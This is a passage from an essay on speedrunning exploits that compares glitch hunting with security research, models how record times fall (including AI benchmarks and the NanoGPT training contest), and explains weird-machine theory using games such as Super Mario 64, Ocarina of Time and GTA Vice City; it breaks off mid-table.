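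One participant, Ramzi, doubted that anyone understood the program well enough to rule out an ordinary glitch. nim replied that players had reconstructed the game's source code partly to settle this question, and had spent many hundreds of hours searching it for a cause. Failed attempts to copy the runner's play are weaker evidence because, as nim noted in TASVideos, small movements of the control stick can change Mario's position by less than a pixel, and the original video quality was poor.

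The cause is still unknown. According to a later forum thread, *Basically there's no proof*, nobody has claimed the bounty, and players no longer need the warp because they have since found ways to complete Tick Tock Clock without pressing A. A hardware error is the most plausible explanation, because a thorough search of the code found nothing. If that is right, players could never have reproduced the warp reliably through play, and having the source code saved them from searching for it indefinitely.

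### Code reading, luck and the methods of security research

Ramzi had proposed fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program random inputs until something unusual happens. Security researchers use it routinely, and they also use symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would lead the program to a given state. Forward and colleagues observe that glitch hunters typically use neither. They study how the program works, try to recreate glitches from isolated reports, or repeat an action many times in case something goes wrong.

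Their example of repetition comes from *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*. Players suspected for years that they could get past a certain barrier early. Someone eventually did it by accident, but it took years more before anyone could reproduce it. With a full record of the inputs from the accident, players might have reproduced it much sooner.

One difficulty with fuzzing is detecting useful glitches. A program can easily detect a crash, but many useful glitches don't cause one, and some look harmless. Cook and colleagues make a similar point about game developers' testing tools, which look for errors that would bother an ordinary player. Ramzi's idea avoided this problem because the script would only have to track Mario's height, but Ramzi didn't know where the game stores that number or how to write the script.

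The tools of the two fields are more alike than their methods. Allan Cecil, who presents TASBot at speedrunning events, spoke about this at the hacker conference DEF CON 24 on 5 August 2016. In the abstract, Cecil (2016), in *Robot Hacks Video Games*, recommends breaking games with emulators as a way to learn how to discover security vulnerabilities. One of the slides matches terms from the two fields:

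| Tool-assisted speedrunning | Computer security | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Save state | Snapshot of a virtual machine (a computer imitated in software) | A complete copy of the machine to return to |
| Frame advance | One step of a virtual machine's processor | A pause after each step for inspection |
| Glitch | Vulnerability | A fault that someone may be able to use |
| Arbitrary code execution | Exploit | Deliberate use of such a fault |
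| Console verification | Evil maid attack (tampering with an unattended computer) | Physical access to the real machine |

Save states and snapshots are practically the same, but other pairs match less closely. A processor runs thousands of instructions in one frame, and code execution is just one kind of exploit, though the most powerful. The list has no counterpart to fuzzing, which fits what Forward and colleagues observed eight years later.

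### More search or better search?

Players found the deep exploits after spending many more hours on these games, but also after getting much better tools. The claim that harder search finds new kinds of exploit therefore combines two causes, more time and better tools. Players might have found the same exploits in far fewer hours with today's tools, or never found them with the tools of 1998. Hours are also a poor measure of search if one hour with save states can replace hundreds without them.

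The best comparison comes from *Ocarina of Time*, where players saw nearly the same clue in 2007 and in 2019. They turned it into code execution only in 2019, when they had better tools for examining memory. This suggests that the tools mattered more than another twelve years of looking for clues. The comparison is imperfect because players had also learned a great deal about the game in those years, some of it with the same tools.

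The disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* supports the same conclusion, since extra hours with emulators that got the picture chip slightly wrong could have misled the search. But the search began with an accidental crash, which better tools didn't produce. The barrier skip in *Wind Waker* also depended on an accident, and the more people play a game, the more accidents they will see.

In the A Button Challenge, the number of presses fell by almost half in the last four months of 2013, after players had worked on it for more than a decade. New tools are unlikely to explain this, because emulators with save states had existed for years. The timing fits the arrival of pannenkoek2012, who used familiar tools to pursue an objective that had received little attention. Progress therefore depends on what people search for, as well as how long and how well they search.

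People have long searched *Super Mario 64* with good tools, yet its record routes still rely on movement and progress exploits. nim considered code execution almost certainly impossible except on the Wii version. Experts had said much the same about the moat door and about *Super Mario Bros.*, though nim could draw on the source code. A writer who had found a way to run code in another Nintendo 64 game, *Morita Shogi 64*, took a quick look at the source code and noticed that *Super Mario 64* writes to the wrong part of memory if a stored sound setting is too large. The writer could see how this might disable part of the title screen's code, but gave up trying to turn it into an exploit and left the problem to anyone who wanted it.

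## Do record times fall in jumps or in ever smaller steps?

The any% record in *Ocarina of Time* has fallen by 99% since 2003, with large drops as late as the 2020s. The record in *Super Mario Bros.* has fallen by only half since 1999, and runners had made more than 90% of that gain by early 2004. Researchers have studied the records of many games to find out which pattern is more typical.

### From dates to record numbers

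*Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (Sevilla, 2021) collected 1,462 runs from 22 categories in 15 games. In most categories, the records fell quickly at first and then in ever smaller steps. Some categories showed what Sevilla called cascades, in which progress slowed, picked up in a burst, and then slowed again. He presumed that sudden discoveries caused the bursts.

Sevilla also tried to forecast records by extending simple trends, but this worked no better than guessing that the record would stay the same. While discussing the study with readers, he tried again using the number of earlier records instead of the date, and his forecasts of the last record in each category were more accurate than that guess. He took this as a sign that progress depends on how much people play a game, which the number of records reflects better than the date does. One reader noticed that in many of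 the games the best time was less than three times as fast as the first. *Ocarina of Time* is far from typical, since its best time is more than a hundred times as fast as the 2003 record.

Erdil and Sevilla based their 2023 model on the number of earlier records. They used every category from the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com in October 2022 that had at least 50 records.

### The power law in numbers

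The model is:

log log (*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) = *a* + *b* log *t* + error

*R*ₜ is the *t*-th record, so the ratio compares a record with the one that replaced it. The logarithms are natural ones. Without the error term, undoing the outer logarithm gives:

log (*R*ₜ / *R*ₜ₊₁) = *e*ᵃ × *t*ᵇ

When gains are small, the left side is almost exactly the fraction by which the new record cut the time, so *a* sets the size of the first gain and *b* sets how fast the gains shrink. If *b* were −1, the tenth gain would be a tenth of the first. Each category has its own *a* and *b*, but the model assumes that they scatter around common averages, so it can forecast a category with few records by using records from the others.

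Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first 10 records in each category and, separately, to the first 50. The average values were *a* = −2.03 and *b* = −1.30 for 10 records, and *a* = −2.48 and *b* = −0.93 for 50. The figures below are not from the paper. They are calculated from these averages, without the error term.

| | Fit to first 10 records | Fit to first 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gain, 1st improvement | 12% | 8% |
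| Typical gain, 10th improvement | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Typical gain, 50th improvement | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Total fall after 50 improvements | 32% | 34% |
| Total fall after 1,000 improvements | 37% | 54% |
| Total fall after any number of improvements | At most 41% | No limit |

The two fits nearly agree on the total gain after 50 improvements but predict different totals later. Gains that follow a power law add up to a limited total only if *b* is below −1. At −1.30, an endless series of records would remove only 41% of the original time. At −0.93, the total grows without limit, though it would take about a million records to remove 85%. Since no run can take zero seconds, the 50-record fit must eventually fail. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that their estimates are too close to −1 to show whether the typical category is approaching a limit.

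The *Super Mario Bros.* record has fallen by 50%, which is not far from either fit, but the *Ocarina of Time* any% record has fallen much further than either fit predicts. It has fallen by 78% since July 2019 alone, almost twice the total fall that the 10-record fit allows over a category's entire history. Under the 50-record fit, a typical category would need more than ten billion records to fall as far as *Ocarina of Time* has since 2003.

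These totals leave out the error term and the differences between categories, both of which make large falls less surprising. With the error term, some gains are much larger than typical, and they add more to the total than unusually small gains take away. This raises the limit under the 10-record fit from 41% to roughly 54%. The same fit implies that almost one in five categories has a *b* above −1, and therefore no limit. So the model does not rule out a history like that of *Ocarina of Time*, but its averages describe such a history poorly.

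### What the forecasts missed

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla used the 10-record fit to predict the size of each of the 1,481 later improvements. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicts no change. The model's average error was 0.59%, against 0.77% for the baseline. The mean L2 error was 3.20% for the model and 3.33% for the baseline. This measure squares the errors, so a few big misses can dominate it.

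The model reduced the average error by almost a quarter, but reduced the L2 error, which gives large misses more weight, by only 4%. Erdil and Sevilla trace the largest errors to a few big improvements that none of their models could predict. The model forecast routine progress well, but the improvements it missed are the ones most likely to come from a new kind of exploit.

The baseline always predicts no change, so its error is the size of the improvement. After the tenth record, the average improvement was 0.77%, but a few were large enough to push the L2 error above 3%. When the forecasts start from the twentieth record, the L2 error drops to about 1.35%, so most of the very large improvements after the tenth record must have come before about the twentieth.

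In a separate test, Erdil and Sevilla predicted when new records would arrive. Their forecasts of the record eight weeks ahead had an L2 error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for the baseline.

They left trend breaks out of the model because they had too few to study. They judged by eye that no category shows two breaks, which conflicts with Sevilla's 2021 description of some categories, where discoveries "periodically interrupted" the slowdown. The any% history of *Ocarina of Time* also seems to contain at least two breaks, from the wrong warp in 2012 and stale reference manipulation in 2020.

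### More than lucky attempts

Fast progress could come from luck alone if people make enough attempts. Suppose every attempt is a random draw from a fixed range of times. If the record is in the top 10% of attempts, it takes about 10 more attempts to beat it. The next record is in about the top 5%, so beating that one takes about 20. Erdil and Sevilla show that the wait for a new record would eventually grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each record.

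In the speedrunning data, the waits between records stay the same or grow slowly. Either the number of attempts rises very fast, or the attempts get better because runners practise, find new tricks and build better tools. We cannot tell from record times which of these is happening. As Erdil and Sevilla point out, a model of random attempts can fit almost any series if the modeller can choose both the number of attempts and the range of times.

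Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *On the Records*, also found that random draws from a fixed range match almost none of their 171 record series, which come from sports, games, biology and technology. In some series, such as the tallest building and the largest pumpkin, slow progress was followed by a period of large and frequent gains. The researchers wrote the paper in 72 hours as an experiment, so it is better as a survey of patterns than as a test of their causes.

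Their study of marathons shows that the spread of finishing times can change while the record barely moves. The course record in New York fell by 15% in its first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40. Meanwhile, the times of the top 100 finishers drew closer together in the early 1980s and later spread out again.

A speedrunning record also leaves out discoveries that do not yet save time. The *Ocarina of Time* record fell slowly between 2015 and 2019, while players were gaining tools that would help them understand the boomerang glitch. A forecaster who saw only the times would have had no warning of the glitch.

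### How a new category can hide a jump

Erdil and Sevilla treat each category as a separate series. If a community puts a new exploit in its own category, the old series does not reflect the discovery.

In *Submission #3413*, Masterjun presented a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario World* that took 2 minutes 36.40 seconds, and a TASVideos judge accepted it as a new category. The run used a glitch in which Yoshi eats "nothing", and according to TASVideos, people argued heatedly over how to classify it. The site now has separate branches for runs that use the game's warps and runs that trigger the ending with a glitch. TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario World* gives their best times as 9:54.35 and 41.68 seconds respectively. Someone who studied only the first branch would not learn that a run can finish the game about 14 times faster.

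Human leaderboards can hide a jump in the same way. Each time players found a way to finish *Super Mario 64* with fewer stars, the older requirement could remain as a separate category. TASVideos (2026) published a new 16-star tool-assisted run in January 2026, more than 18 years after players had learned to finish with no stars. In *Ocarina of Time*, the new glitch stayed in any%, so the drop is visible in that category's times.

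The 50-record minimum may also hide jumps, because a category that reaches a very low time in a few big steps might never get to 50 records. But the minimum also selects games that people have searched for a long time, which gives them more chances to find a deep exploit. It is hard to say which effect is stronger. Erdil and Sevilla got similar results from 53 categories in the 1,000 most popular games, but those categories also had at least 50 records each.

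### What tool-assisted records add

A human record depends on execution as well as discovery, so it can lag years behind a discovery, as it did with the flagpole glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* One of Sevilla's readers therefore suggested studying tool-assisted runs, where execution is not a limit. Sevilla agreed, having already listed such a dataset as a possible next step.

TASVideos lists 18 successive runs of *Super Mario 64* that aim to finish the game as fast as possible, and their publication history may suggest how record times fall. I calculated the percentages myself.

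| Published | Stars or keys in the route | Time | Reduction since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | 16 stars | 16:27 | |
| May 2007 | 16 stars | 15:08 | 8%, in four steps |
| August 2007 | 1 star | 6:47 | 55%, in one step |
| November 2007 | 1 star | 6:43 | 1%, in two steps |
| December 2007 | 0 stars | 5:47 | 14%, in one step |
| April 2012 | 0 stars | 5:02 | 13%, in seven steps |
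| November 2016 | 1 key | 4:21 | 14%, in one step |
| July 2021 | 1 key | 4:19 | 1%, in one step |

Three of the 17 improvements account for 82% of the time saved. Each came with a route that skipped something the earlier route required: first 15 of the stars, then the last star, then a key. The median improvement was only 1.5%.

The step in 2016 was the sixteenth improvement. The two fits to human records give a typical gain of 0.4% or 0.6% at that point, so the actual gain was more than 20 times as large as either fit suggests. It came early in the sequence of records but very late in time, 20 years after the game's release and more than four years after the previous run. A model based on a record's place in the sequence cannot show this difference.

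A single published tool-assisted run can also combine many discoveries, which makes progress look more sudden than it was. TASVideos attributes the 2016 gain to the Moat Skip (the way through the underwater door), new strategies and "extreme optimizations", so part of the 14% came from ordinary refinement.

In the *Super Mario World* branch for triggering the ending, record times fell in large drops and then in tiny ones. The first run took 2:36.40, and the April 2013 run cut this to about 1:40. *Submission #4315* (Masterjun, 2014) cut the time to 41.98 seconds. Over the next five years, players saved 18 frames. *Submission #4797* (BrunoVisnadi, Amaraticando and Masterjun, 2015) saved ten of them, and *Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) saved the other eight.

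The number of times the makers of these runs went back to a save state is not a reliable measure of the work on each run. The count is 6,394 for the 2014 run and 23,022 for the 2015 run, which suggests far more work for a much smaller gain. But the 2019 run's count is only 117 higher than the 2015 run's, probably because its makers started from the older file.

These two famous games show that one game can have several such jumps, including some that would not show up in the human categories. They are not a representative sample, though, and many other games may have no such jumps.

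Even a complete set of tool-assisted times would not show how deep the exploits are, because a deeper exploit does not always save more time. All three large drops in *Super Mario 64* came from exploits of movement and progress. Get Item Manipulation in *Ocarina of Time* is one level deeper than these, but it saved little more than a minute.

### What the model implied for machine learning

Erdil and Sevilla studied speedruns hoping to learn about AI progress, where record series are short. Their machine-learning data covered 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks (standard tests) up to November 2021, and no benchmark had more than 13 improvements.

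For the benchmarks, *b* averaged −0.57, so gains shrank more slowly than in speedrunning. The tenth improvement would typically be about 27% as large as the first, compared with 12% under the 50-record fit for speedruns. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were not close to their limits, while speedrun records arguably were.

They also estimated how often a sudden large improvement would occur. According to *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research organisation where both worked, about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times larger than recent ones. The calculation in the paper gives a factor of about 7.4 instead of ten. Both factors are relative to recent gains, which may be tiny. After 50 speedrun records, a typical gain is about 0.2%, so one ten times as large would be only 2%.

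This was a cautious view from 2023. The series were too short to show whether the gains followed a power law or shrank in some other way, but the model predicted each benchmark's last improvement better than a baseline that assumed no change, with an L2 error of 16.9% against 24.0%.

### A speedrun for training a language model

Newer data come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that resembles a video game speedrun more closely. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight graphics processors of the same type. Zanolini and Le (2026) studied its records in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a paper on how such contests should pay their participants. Between May 2024 and August 2026, 92 records reduced the time from 45 minutes to 40 seconds.

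The median record cut the previous time by 1.2%. Six records cut it by more than 20%, and five of those were among the first twelve. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists what changed in the early records. Better settings and a different way of representing word order cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4. The next record, at 24.9 minutes, introduced Muon, a new rule for updating the model during training. A later record combined several changes to the model's structure and cut the time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2.

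Zanolini and Le found a similar pattern in a contest to speed up a defence against quantum attacks. The contest's fifth improvement, on the second day, raised the score by 159%, while the median improvement was 1.35%. Most of the largest gains in the speedrunning data also came early in the series.

But in the NanoGPT contest the small steps added up to far more than they usually do in games. The tenth record was 7.8 minutes, and the next 82 improvements cut that by another 91%, though only two of them cut the time by more than 20%. Record times can therefore fall a long way without many jumps. How much the early steps contributed depends on the scale used. The first ten account for 85% of the minutes saved, but only 43% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, where halving the time always counts the same.

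One likely reason for the difference is that entrants can rewrite the program they are timing, while speedrunners can't change the game. Entrants also build on each other's work, and they changed Muon again in 11 later records. Some of the smallest steps may be partly luck, because training times vary between runs and entrants choose which of their results to post.

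## Why do the deep exploits exist, and would every game break if searched long enough?

Speedrunners can only find the mistakes a game's programmers made, so how far a record can fall depends on what those mistakes allow.

Forward and colleagues took their 237 Mario glitches from Super Mario Wiki and matched each one to a type of mistake in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue that software engineers use. The catalogue covered 25 of the types they found, and they wrote seven new ones for the rest. They then sorted all 32 types into families:

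| Family | Glitches | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 107 | 45% | If a hammer kills Mario on a vine, he restarts the level climbing an invisible one |
| Errors | 46 | 19% | If Mario turns round just before he enters a wall, the program pushes him out of the far side |
| Input and numbers | 42 | 18% | A player who loses a life while holding 128 gets a game over |
| Code quality | 21 | 9% | A Bullet Bill works as a lift when the timer is low |
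| Environment | 20 | 8% | A badly placed boundary wall lets Mario reach the castle roof early |
| Misused functions | 1 | Under 1% | The game crashes because a mole has no suitable hole to come out of |

Time and state mistakes involve the order of events or data left over from an earlier situation. The rabbit glitch and the zero-second footrace in *Super Mario 64* are both examples, because in each the game acts on an outdated check. In the footrace, the program decides to start the race when Mario comes near his opponent, Koopa the Quick, but if Mario is in the air at that moment, it doesn't start the clock until he lands.

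The seven new types account for 58 glitches, about a quarter of the total. The most common is a badly drawn boundary, which most software can't have because it contains no space to move around in. Another is the entity limit, where a game tries to load more objects than it has room for. In the Mario games this usually did no more than make an enemy invisible, but an overfull row of enemies later led to code execution in the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.*

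Forward and colleagues think games behave strangely partly because they have to keep running. Other software can refuse an unusual request or crash. A crash in a game would destroy the player's progress, so the game usually carries on with whatever data it has.

The researchers didn't use the source code, so they may have some causes wrong. They reproduced nearly all the glitches in the three older games but lacked the skill to do the same in *Super Mario 64*. The study lists 17 glitches in *Super Mario 64* that happen because the game acts on an outdated check, and none in the older games. Different people made the initial classifications for *Super Mario 64* and for the older games, which could explain part of this contrast, although the whole group later agreed on the results. The study also lists no reads past the end of a table in *Super Mario World*, even though the credits warp depends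 on one.

Most of the 237 glitches don't lead to deep exploits. Only ten clearly involve reading or writing outside the proper area of memory. The most common type, with 32 glitches, is incomplete cleanup, such as the invisible vine. Keeping a pointer to an unloaded rock in *Ocarina of Time* is a similar mistake, but it gave players control of the processor because of what the program went on to do with the leftover data.

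### How a mistake becomes a machine

Security researchers call the result of such a mistake a weird machine. According to Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term first appeared in a 2009 talk. In a later talk, Dullien (2011) credited the term to the computer scientist Sergey Bratus and described the underlying ideas as folklore among people who build exploits. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) then defined the term precisely.

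He starts with the machine the developer meant to build. It has a set of states, and each input moves it from one state to another. In one state of *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, Mario might be standing on the ground with three lives, and pressing jump leads to a state in which he is rising. The console is a general-purpose computer, so the program has to imitate the intended machine by changing numbers in memory.

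The possible arrangements of memory fall into three groups. Some represent an intended state. Others occur while the program is partway through a change, and these are harmless if they always lead to an intended state, whatever the player presses. The rest are weird states. The 2 kibibytes of working memory in an NES have about 10⁴⁹³² possible arrangements, and only a tiny fraction can mean anything in a particular game.

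A program that enters a weird state may keep running. It then applies instructions that the developer wrote for intended states to data that fits none of those states. Each button press still changes memory, but no longer in the way the designer planned. The resulting computer is Dullien's weird machine. Its instructions are the player's inputs, so a sequence of inputs is a program. The slogan "Any input is a program", from *Page Fault Liberation Army* (Bratus and Bangert, 2013), makes the same point.

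A tool-assisted run of *Final Fantasy VI* on TASVideos shows how ordinary instructions can have this effect. The game uses a stored number to choose one of five routines, numbered 0 to 4. If the player uses an item that isn't a weapon, the number can be anything. For a few items, including a gold hairpin, it is 7, which sends the processor to an unrelated part of the game's code. The instruction there changes the stack pointer, which the processor uses to find return addresses. That corrupts the stack and eventually gives the player full control, even though the game's programmers wrote every instruction that runs up to that point.

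*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) calls such borrowed pieces of code "weird instructions". One of its examples works like the file-name trick behind the *Ocarina of Time* record, except that the program's list contains free blocks of memory instead of lights. Attackers knew this method long before speedrunners began using it in 2021.

The theory helps explain why longer search can lead to a new kind of exploit. As long as a game stays in intended states, a player who searches harder can find only a better sequence of designed moves. The route still has to pass through the levels, because the designers connected the states that way. In a weird state the same buttons do different things, and those connections no longer hold. The time saved then depends little on how much runners could still trim from each level.

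But the theory doesn't cover how hard a weird state is to reach, or what a player can do from there. Dullien stresses that nobody knows the power of a weird machine in advance, because nobody designed it to be programmed, and some are almost useless. By his definition, even the wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* seems to involve a weird state. Mario's foot inside the wall would be harmless if the program always pushed him out, but pressing the jump button in that frame starts another jump. The resulting machine can do little else. The theory therefore applies to shallow and deep exploits alike, and Bratus and Bangert wished for a finer scale of exploit power.

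Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes the attitude that helps people find weird machines. A speedrunner learns to ignore the walls, speed limits and fixed order of levels that ordinary players see, and to see only numbers in memory, some of which happen to represent a wall. Gwern compares this to how the burglar Bill Mason got into a hotel office. Mason had been looking for doors because the architect wanted people to use doors, but the office door was well guarded. He instead broke into the room next door and cut through the wall of its closet.

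Gwern also argues that such ways in must exist unless somebody carefully removes them, because "permission" or "a locked door" is a property of the whole system, and the bits it is made of have no such meaning. This explains why programmers leave gaps without noticing, but it doesn't show that a player with a controller can reach them, or that reaching one would be useful.

### One flipped bit

Dullien shows that a program can enter a weird state and still be safe. His example is a small program that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. When someone sends a password, the program returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The program is secure if an attacker can't do better than guessing. There are 2³² possible passwords, about four billion, so *n* guesses should succeed with a probability of at most *n* / 2³².

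He then gives the attacker the unrealistic power to pause the program once, at any moment, and flip any single bit in its stored data.

One version of the program uses a linked list. Each record takes up three cells, which hold the password, the secret and the address of the next record. The attacker first adds and removes pairs until one of his own records sits directly before the victim's in memory. He then flips a bit that raises the address of his record by 1, so that the program starts reading it one cell too late:

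| Cell | What it really holds | How the program now reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Second cell of the attacker's record | The attacker's secret | A password |
| Third cell of the attacker's record | An address | A secret |
| First cell of the victim's record | The victim's password | The address of the next record |

The attacker sends his own secret as if it were a password. The program finds a match and deletes the "record" by writing an address into the last of the three cells. This replaces the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict, which is 12 in Dullien's example. The attacker then sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

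The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array, with no addresses to corrupt, and searches it from the beginning every time. A flipped bit can change a password or a secret, but this gives the attacker no useful new information. A flip can also produce two kinds of weird state, in which a password appears twice or a secret is zero. Dullien proves that neither helps the attacker. An attacker who can't flip bits could get the same output with at most 10,000 extra requests, which is too few to matter among four billion passwords.

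Dullien's condition for safety is therefore that nothing an attacker can do from a weird state gives him a significant advantage over an attacker who never enters one. Meeting this condition made the program slower, because searching the whole array takes longer than following a linked list. Old consoles had little speed to spare, and Forward and colleagues note that the tricks programmers used to make games run faster on them are known to cause bugs.

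The proof covers one flipped bit in a 45-line program, and Dullien leaves two of its steps for readers to check against the code. But he writes that, given enough time to prepare an exploit, "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule", and that complexity favours the attacker.

This is the closest the theory comes to predicting that every game would break, but it assumes that the attacker already has a way into a weird state. Speedrunners can't flip a bit of their choice, so they have to find a glitch that does it using only the controls. According to -7, finding such a bug is the difficult part in practice.

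### To the last mission by way of a hardware shop

*Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, a crime game from 2002, broke in the same way at a different level. Its missions are scripts, which are lists of commands that a part of the game called the interpreter carries out one at a time. When a script calls a subroutine, the interpreter saves the place to return to on the script's own stack.

Two players, husho and Patrick, were documenting what happens when a player starts one mission during another. According to Nick007J's *Technical Explanation of Script Stack Underflow (SSU)*, husho wondered what would happen if a script tried to return when its stack was empty. The game crashed, but husho's log showed that the script had first gone to address 200. Nick007J, who had tried this before and always got 0, started to investigate where the 200 came from.

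The game stores the height of the stack as a number from 0 to 65,535. Subtracting 1 from 0 gives 65,535, so the interpreter reads the return address from entry 65,535 of a very short stack. At 4 bytes per entry, that is about 262,000 bytes too far. For some scripts, this location falls among the missions' variables. One of these variables is a timer for the shopkeeper in a hardware store. If the player kills or robs him, the timer later holds the number of milliseconds since he disappeared.

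The script that starts the final mission is at bytes 53,475 to 53,716. A player who comes back to the shop about 53.5 seconds after the shopkeeper disappeared can therefore set the return point to the final mission. The window is about a quarter of a second, and many values within it crash the game because they point to the middle of a command. Nick007J estimated that about 20% work, while *Not All Exploits Are Bad*, a later article on the exploit, gives 26.67%.

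The script that returns too often handles property purchases, and it has to be in the right place in memory. The game has 128 slots for scripts and fills them from the last one down. In the original method, the property script needed slot 67, so 60 other scripts had to be running. The game starts with 51. Completing a mission called The Party ten times removes one script and adds ten, which brings the total to 60.

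Before the discovery, the record was 53 minutes. Runners then got it down to 8 minutes 11 seconds, although they still had to play the final mission.

In *Technical-er Explanation of Script Stack Underflow (SSU)*, Nick007J credits "insane pure luck" for the address leading to something players could control. The compiler, which turned the developers' source code into processor instructions, had arranged the game's data in an unusual order. With another compiler, the same mistake might only have caused a crash.

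In *Grand Theft Auto* (2019), Decicus recalled that players had wondered for four years whether the next game, *San Andreas*, had a similar skip. They found one in 2019, with a different cause. If the player starts a side mission at a certain point in the mission "Ryder", the interpreter continues from the wrong place. According to GTABase's *Beating GTA San Andreas in 15 Minutes*, it then reads a variable as the command to call a subroutine and the game's clock as the subroutine's address. The player can therefore choose where the interpreter jumps by acting at the right millisecond. Rock Paper Shotgun's *New GTA* reported that the record fell from almost four hours to 25 minutes.

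These exploits give the player about as much control as SethBling's 45-second run of *Super Mario World*, which also jumped to the developers' own code. In *Vice City*, however, the processor keeps executing the interpreter's instructions correctly while the interpreter runs the wrong script.

### Would better engineering have stopped them?

Programmers can avoid some of these faults by using a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from going outside the bounds of a table or following a pointer to something it has already removed. In such a language, the read past the end of a table in *Super Mario World*, the stale pointer in *Ocarina of Time* and the 65,535th entry in *Vice City* would each have stopped the program or never occurred.

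Most glitches would have survived, though. In a memory-safe *Super Mario 64*, Mario could still get through the door with the rabbit, because the language allows every step of that glitch. The game would probably keep most of its shallow exploits and have fewer ways to reach the deep ones. Some deep ones might remain, since a memory-safe language protects the interpreter's own memory but doesn't check that the interpreter is running the right line of a mission.

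Code that nobody can overwrite offers less protection than one might expect. Read-only code rules out the known method in the cartridge version of *Super Mario Bros.*, but players of *Super Mario World* got round it by putting their instructions in working memory. Later computers can refuse to execute anything in memory meant for data. Bratus and colleagues describe how attackers had got round this by 1997 by using code already present in the target. By 2000 they were stringing several pieces of it together. In Dullien's linked-list example, the attacker doesn't redirect the processor at all. Players of *Super Mario World* likewise found a way to reach the credits by changing only the game mode.

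According to Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018), attackers and defenders have been countering each other's methods since 1988, and the defences have made successful attacks harder. Dullien prefers defences that detect corrupted data and stop the program at once. Games tend to keep running instead, because players would rather see a strange enemy than lose an hour's progress. He also doubts that randomising the layout of memory, a protection old consoles lack, slows an attacker who targets the same system repeatedly.

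Patches can end a search before it gets far. Publishers seldom patched older games, though Forward and colleagues note that online distribution is changing this. Developers also choose what to fix. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) describes a company that patched a bug which let players avoid paying for an advantage, but declared a milder bug in another of its games a feature. Speedrunners of an offline game can often keep using an old version, but players of an online game usually have to accept the update. The game then changes while they are searching it, which is one reason to be careful about generalising from cartridge games to other software.

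### Games that have not broken

*Ocarina of Time*, *Super Mario World* and *Vice City* are well known for deep exploits because players managed to break them. Nobody writes a technical explanation of code execution that players failed to find, so anyone who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often long search succeeds.

To correct for this, we would need to know the number of games that players have searched hard and the number of those in which they gained control of the program. No such count appears to exist. Informal lists of games with code execution contain about thirty titles, while *Not All Exploits Are Bad* gives the number of games on speedrun.com as 46,900. The resulting ratio, below 0.1%, means little because most of those games have few runners and probably nobody has looked for code execution in them. A count would also depend on how strictly code execution is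 defined. Some participants in Nach's thread favoured a strict standard that would exclude *Vice City*.

People who look for code execution also choose their targets. According to *shogihax* (2020), its author wanted a cheap way to run home-made programs on a Nintendo 64. *Morita Shogi 64* was attractive because it is the only official game for the console with a modem in the cartridge, which made it easy to send the game arbitrary data. Achieving code execution in that game is poor evidence that it is possible in games whose only input is a controller.

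A fairer sample would be games chosen for another reason. Forward and colleagues picked four Mario games because they are famous, old and well documented. In their ordinary cartridge versions, players have achieved code execution in *Super Mario Bros. 3* and *Super Mario World*, but not in *Super Mario 64*, or in *Super Mario Bros.* without another cartridge. Two out of four is far more than 0.1%, but even if these games were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. They also share a publisher, and all four ran on consoles with few protections.

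*Super Mario 64* is the best candidate for a game that won't break, since players have searched it so much. In Forward and colleagues' sample, half the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* involve bad input or numbers, compared with 5% in *Super Mario 64*. They suggest the share is lower because Nintendo's programmers had gained experience and were using a higher-level language. But a single suitable mistake can be enough to break a game, and players broke *Super Mario World* even though it has only five glitches of this type on their list.

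Newer consoles may be harder still. Ciro Santilli wrote on his personal website, in *tool assisted speedrun*, that code execution was becoming rarer on them and that the Nintendo 64 was the frontier as of 2020, but he gave no figures. Better protection could explain the trend, but players have also had less time with the newer games, which could explain it too.

Experts have often been wrong to call a fault harmless. Dullien lists several bugs, including random bit flips in faulty memory chips, that much of the security community thought were useless to attackers and that attackers later exploited. The same thing happened with the moat door in *Super Mario 64* and with code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* A long failure to find an exploit therefore doesn't prove there is none. An exploit doesn't always exist, though, since Dullien's array would resist his bit-flipping attacker however long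 the attacker searched. More search can only find what a program already allows, and nobody knows how to prove what a game as large as *Super Mario 64* allows.

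## What do the rule categories show about how much exploits are worth?

When a community bans an exploit in one category and allows it in another, runners keep searching the same program under both sets of rules. The difference between the two records shows roughly how much time runners lose without the exploit. Comparing the record before and after a discovery is less reliable, because runners also improve in other ways. In *Ocarina of Time*, for example, just under seven of the 13 minutes saved since 2019 depend on stale reference manipulation.

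The table gives such pairs for four games. The glitchless time for *Super Mario Bros.* comes from GamesRadar+ and the 16-star time for *Super Mario 64* from Nintendo Wire.

| Game | Runs by | Stricter rules | Time | Looser rules | Time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros.* | People | Glitchless | 5:02.685 | Any% | 4:54.299 | 3% |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Tools | Glitchless | 5:02.485 | Any%, never pressing left and right together | 4:54.265 | 3% |
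| *Super Mario 64* | People | 16 stars | 14:32 | No stars | 6:29 | 55% |
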